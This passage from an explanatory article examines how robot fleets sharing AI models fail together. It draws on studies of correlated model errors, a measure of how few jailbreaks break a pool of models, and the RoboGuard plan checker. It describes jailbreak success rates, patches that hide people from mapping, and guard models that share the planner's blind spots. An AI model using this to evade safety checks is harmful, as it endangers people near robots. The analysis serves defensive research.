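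The advantage of using four models depends on the models failing independently. If each model has a 10 percent chance of failing, and a tenth of that risk comes from a weakness all four share, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 1 percent. That is a hundred times higher than if the models were independent.

| Share of the fleet lost | One model | Four independent models | Four models that share a tenth of their risk |
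|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| Half or more | 10% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Three quarters or more | 10% | 0.37% | 1.3% |
| All | 10% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

### Do different models fail independently?

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that separately built programs will tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without communicating with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before they ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

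In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. Of these 48, 27 made no errors on the million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

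Changing the coding tool often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for some triangles a smaller circle also contains them.

Ron and colleagues also found that combining different programs can help even when their failures are correlated. They formed every group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

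Voting would be harder to arrange on a robot because a task can have several correct movements. If one model steers left around a box and another steers right, averaging the two would drive the robot into the box. Voting would work better on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is in the way. Splitting a fleet between models limits how many robots fail, but each robot still runs only one model, so no vote can correct its mistakes.

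Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others.

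Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and design. They note that a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which used a measure that adjusts for accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An operator who chooses the four best models may therefore get less diversity than one who chooses four mediocre ones.

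A list of suppliers won't always reveal the overlap. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Part of the agreement between models is reasonable, because some applicants are better qualified than others. Still, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances, even though the employers chose their models separately.

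### How many attacks does it take?

All these studies concern ordinary errors, and an attacker can search for inputs that break several models at once. A measure published in October 2026 deals with this directly. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) as the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool:

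SAR = (1/M) × min{|V| : the attacks in V together break at least (1 − δ)M models}

M is the number of models, V is a set of attacks, and |V| is the number of attacks in that set. δ is the share of the pool that the attacker can leave unbroken. A low SAR means a few attacks are enough to break the rest. If no set of attacks can do this, SAR is 1.

Suppose the warehouse runs six models, A to F, and an attacker has three phrases:

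- "Phrase 1" breaks A, B, C and D.
- "Phrase 2" breaks A, B and E.
- "Phrase 3" breaks C, D and F.

Phrases 2 and 3 together break all six models, and no single phrase does, so the SAR for the whole pool is 2/6, or 0.33. The attacker needs only phrase 1 to break half of the models, so the SAR for half the pool is 1/6, or 0.17. If every phrase worked on just one model, the attacker would need six phrases to break them all, and the SAR for the whole pool would be 1. Testing one model at a time would not distinguish these two pools, because the attacker can break every model in both.

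Finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical for a large pool, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. Their program looks for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. In the example, it would start with phrase 1, which breaks four models, and then need both other phrases to break E and F, so it would count three attacks although two are enough. The estimate can be too high but not too low.

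The researchers first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. An attacker limited to faint changes in the image needed more separate attacks when the programs in a pool differed in both design and training than when they differed only in training. The researchers then trained 20 of these varied programs on labels from one shared "teacher" program. The number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the pool fell substantially, although each program was about as hard to break as before.

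Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, which developers often train on the outputs of a stronger model. They tested two pools of models. One had five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, and the other had eight models from five developers. They made 100 harmful requests to each pool and searched for short pieces of text that, when added to the requests, would make as many models as possible comply. The table gives the average number of attacks needed.

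| Models to break | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the six | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Shared teachers made both pools easier to break, perhaps partly because the individual models became weaker. In a separate pool of ten small language models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent during training, while SAR for 85 percent of the pool fell by 15 percent.

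Even before any shared training, a single attack usually broke half of the six original models. If robot models behaved the same way, an operator that split its fleet equally among six of them could lose half the fleet to one attack.

These experiments used language models, not robots, and the attacks only had to produce harmful text. Robot models could lose diversity in a similar way if their developers trained them on data from the same generator, but the experiments didn't test that.

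The results also suggest that diversity mainly raises an attacker's costs. At $200,000 per attack, as in the earlier example, breaking all eight models would cost about $1.08 million originally and about $760,000 after both rounds of shared training. Either sum would deter a small-time extortionist but not a government.

### The case for one model

The calculation for the split fleet assumes that each of the four models is as hard to break as a single shared model. That may be wrong, because the operator has to divide its security budget. Suppose each model gets a quarter of the testing, and the chance that an attacker breaks it doubles to 20 percent. The expected loss doubles to 200 robots. The chance of losing half the fleet or more is 18 percent, compared with 10 percent for the single, well-tested model. The chance of losing everything is only 0.16 percent, so four models are still better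 protection against a total loss.

Faults show up sooner when every robot runs the same model. If a fault strikes each robot about once in 10,000 days, a fleet of 1,000 will show it about every ten days. If the fleet is split evenly among four models, a fault in one model will appear about every 40 days, and engineers will have fewer recordings to diagnose it from. Each update also needs testing on four models instead of one.

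Another option is to keep one model but make its copies slightly different. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), the computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued that uniform software combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. In automated diversity, a tool varies each copy, for example by arranging its memory differently, so that an attack written for one copy may fail on another. A robot maker could similarly vary the system prompt or shift the camera image a little on each robot. This might defeat a malicious phrase or visual pattern that barely works, but attackers already compute adversarial patches to work despite shifts and rotations.

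The best choice for each operator may not be best for everyone who depends on the robots. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), cited by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, found that a group of decision-makers can be worse off if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is the better choice for each of them alone.

Suppose two companies deliver medicines to a hospital by robot. The best available model fails across a whole fleet on one day in 1,000, and the second-best on one day in 500. If both companies choose the best model, the hospital loses both services on one day in 1,000. If they choose different models that fail independently, it loses both on only one day in 500,000. But the company with the second-best model would have twice as many failures, so neither company has much reason to choose that model unless the hospital pays it to do so.

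### Limits on speed, force and space

Safeguards outside the model can protect a uniform fleet as well as a mixed one. Safety-rated limits on speed, force and position are among the simplest. Engineers have designed and assessed these limits to keep working when the robot's main software fails. A separate controller usually measures the robot's movement and cuts the power or applies the brakes if the robot exceeds a limit. The controller doesn't process language, so a jailbreak has no effect on it.

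A speed limit reduces harm because a slower robot hits with less energy and stops in a shorter distance. A 100-kilogram robot has 200 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, but 12.5 joules, one sixteenth as much, at half a metre per second. If its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it travels 1.4 metres before stopping from the higher speed and 0.16 metres from the lower one.

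Driving everywhere at the lower speed would make each trip take four times as long. A zone limit lets the robot move quickly when nobody is near. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the safety controller slows the robot when something enters the zone. The zone has to be larger than the stopping distance, because a person may be walking towards the robot while it brakes.

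According to *open questions in physical ai safety*, an online essay, existing methods handle "action safety" well, and mostly independently of the model. The essay separates this from "decision safety", or whether an action was right in its context, and gives putting a soft toy on a hot stove as an example of a bad decision. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper, adds a third kind, which concerns whether a robot conforms to people's intentions, norms and expectations.

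Physical limits do little to prevent harm from bad decisions. Barez gives the example of a robot that pours boiling water from a kettle. The tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a limit on movement that prevented the burn would also stop the robot from filling the mug. A robot parked in front of an emergency exit is also within every speed and force limit.

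A limit gives little protection if the model can change it, for example through a command like the one in the Unitree Go2 that turns off obstacle avoidance. A zone limit that detects people with the same vision encoder as the robot's main model isn't independent of that model, because one printed pattern might disturb both the limit and the model. A laser scanner avoids this problem because it measures distance, which a printed pattern hardly changes.

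### Emergency stops

An emergency stop button on the robot lets a person halt it when the model fails. In a simple design, pressing the button breaks the circuit that powers the motors, whatever the software is doing. The button works against jailbreaks, patches and backdoors, but someone has to notice the problem and be close enough to press it.

Stopping robots by hand is difficult if the whole fleet fails together. Suppose 20 people are working in a warehouse when all 1,000 of its robots start to malfunction. Each person would have to stop 50 robots, and at half a minute per robot, the last ones would keep moving for 25 minutes. Cutting the power can also cause harm, because a humanoid may fall over and an arm may drop what it is holding.

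### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A plan checker examines the robot's planned actions, so it can catch some bad decisions that physical limits don't prevent. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents one called RoboGuard, designed for robots whose language-model planner produces a list of steps.

The designer first gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not harming people and staying out of hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software keeps a list of nearby places and objects. A second language model, the guard, reads the rules and the list and writes specific constraints. If the list shows a person in aisle 4, the guard may forbid the robot to drive there. The guard doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a jailbreak addressed to the planner doesn't reach the guard directly.

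The guard writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen and in what order. A ban on aisle 4 would look like this:

G(¬goto(aisle_4))

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". An ordinary program then checks the planner's steps against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program replaces it with a plan that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but their proof doesn't show that the guard generated the right constraints.

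Tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harm, including driving into a person and blocking an emergency exit. In simulation, jailbreaks from RoboPAIR led to unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of attempts without the guard and 2.3 percent with it. An attacker with full information about the guard's constraints and map raised the rate with the guard to 5.2 percent. On a real wheeled robot, the guard cut the rate from 100 percent to zero in 35 attempts, though with so few, the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent. The robot completed all its harmless test tasks with the guard running.

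If one jailbreak reached all 1,000 warehouse robots and the simulated rates applied to each, about 23 would carry out an unsafe plan, compared with 923 without the guard. An attacker with time to search for a wording that exploits a gap in the guard's constraints could raise the number above 23.

RoboGuard failed when its constraints were incomplete. Some tests, for example, required the guard to treat a hammer as a possible weapon. Step-by-step reasoning made such gaps less common. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed it, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. An operator who shortened the guard's reasoning to save time would therefore give up some safety.

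RoboGuard also needs an accurate map and a plan it can check. If an adversarial patch hides a person from the mapping software, RoboGuard has no basis for forbidding the robot to drive there. A VLA model may not produce a list of steps, so a developer can't simply add this kind of checker to it. Intruders who control the robot's computer could bypass the checker and send commands directly to the motors.

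The table compares what each safeguard can do about several harms.

| Harm | Speed, force and zone limits | Emergency stop on the robot | Plan checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into a person | Prevent or soften the collision if the sensors detect the person | Helps if someone presses it in time | Can block the plan if the person is on the map |
| Arm pours boiling water on a hand | Usually miss it | Usually too late | Can block it only if the map and the plan show the danger |
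| Robot blocks an emergency exit | Miss it | Leaves the robot in the way | Can block the plan if its rules cover exits |
| Robot secretly films someone | Miss it | May leave the camera running | Can block the plan if its rules cover privacy |
| Whole fleet stops | Don't help, and may cause it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help, and may cause it |

### Layers inside and outside the model

Since each safeguard misses something, several researchers recommend combining them. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, a paper in *Science Robotics*, argue for layered protection that takes account of the robot's surroundings. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises their three lines of defence:

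- Explicit written rules for the model, which developers can put in its system prompt.
- Safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement.
- Training data that helps the model learn which actions are safe in which situations.

Robey told Penn Engineering that shutting a robot down at a predefined limit was often sufficient in the past, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. He thinks robots that respond to many kinds of input need more layers of protection.

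Of those layers, written rules and safety training both depend on the shared model, so one jailbreak may defeat them across the fleet. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that safety training improves a model's average behaviour but offers no protection against adversarial prompts. The separate safety checks are the best candidates for an independent safeguard, provided that they don't use the same model.

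### When the safeguard shares the model's weakness

In the RoboGuard experiments, the planner and the guard both ran on GPT-4o. The guard doesn't see the user's words, which protects it from a direct jailbreak but not from a gap in GPT-4o's knowledge. If GPT-4o tends to overlook the danger of a certain chemical, the planner may send the robot to fetch it, and the guard may not write a constraint to prevent this. Every robot with the same planner and guard models could make the same mistake.

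When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade another, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure such overlap. The article is about AI systems that write and check software, but the method would also suit a robot's guard. It compares how often the checker misses the model's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source:

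ratio = (miss rate on the model's own errors) / (miss rate on independent errors)

Suppose a guard misses 2 percent of the unsafe plans that human testers write, but 20 percent of those that the robot's own model produces. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 10. A ratio of 1 would mean that the guard and the model fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail together. If a jailbreak led 300 warehouse robots to make one unsafe plan each, six plans would get past the guard at the 2 percent rate, but about 60 would at the 20 percent rate.

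A guard model from a different supplier may still have been trained on much of the same public data. Ghanem argues that fixed checks in ordinary code can restore independence for the faults they cover. For example, a rule that no robot may enter the loading bay while its door is open works however the model interprets the scene. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, so a model is more useful for dangers nobody listed. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether systems that build, defend and test software all fail together when they share a model.

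Updates can be another shared weakness. If one signing key covers both the model and the safety controller's software, anyone who steals it can change the model and disable the controller's protection. A separate key for the controller would reduce this risk.

A remote emergency stop creates a similar problem if it relies on the same cloud service as the model. Suppose the warehouse has one button that sends a stop command to all 1,000 robots through the scheduling service. Pressing it is much faster than having 20 people run from robot to robot. But if the attacker has taken over the scheduling service to send the harmful instructions, they can also block the stop command.

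The operator could instead make every robot stop unless it receives an all-clear signal each second. A lost connection would then halt the robots rather than leave them out of control. But any network failure would halt the whole fleet, and an attacker could stop it just by jamming the signal. An attacker who controlled the scheduling service could keep sending the all-clear along with the harmful instructions, so the operator would have to send the signal from a separate system with its own keys.
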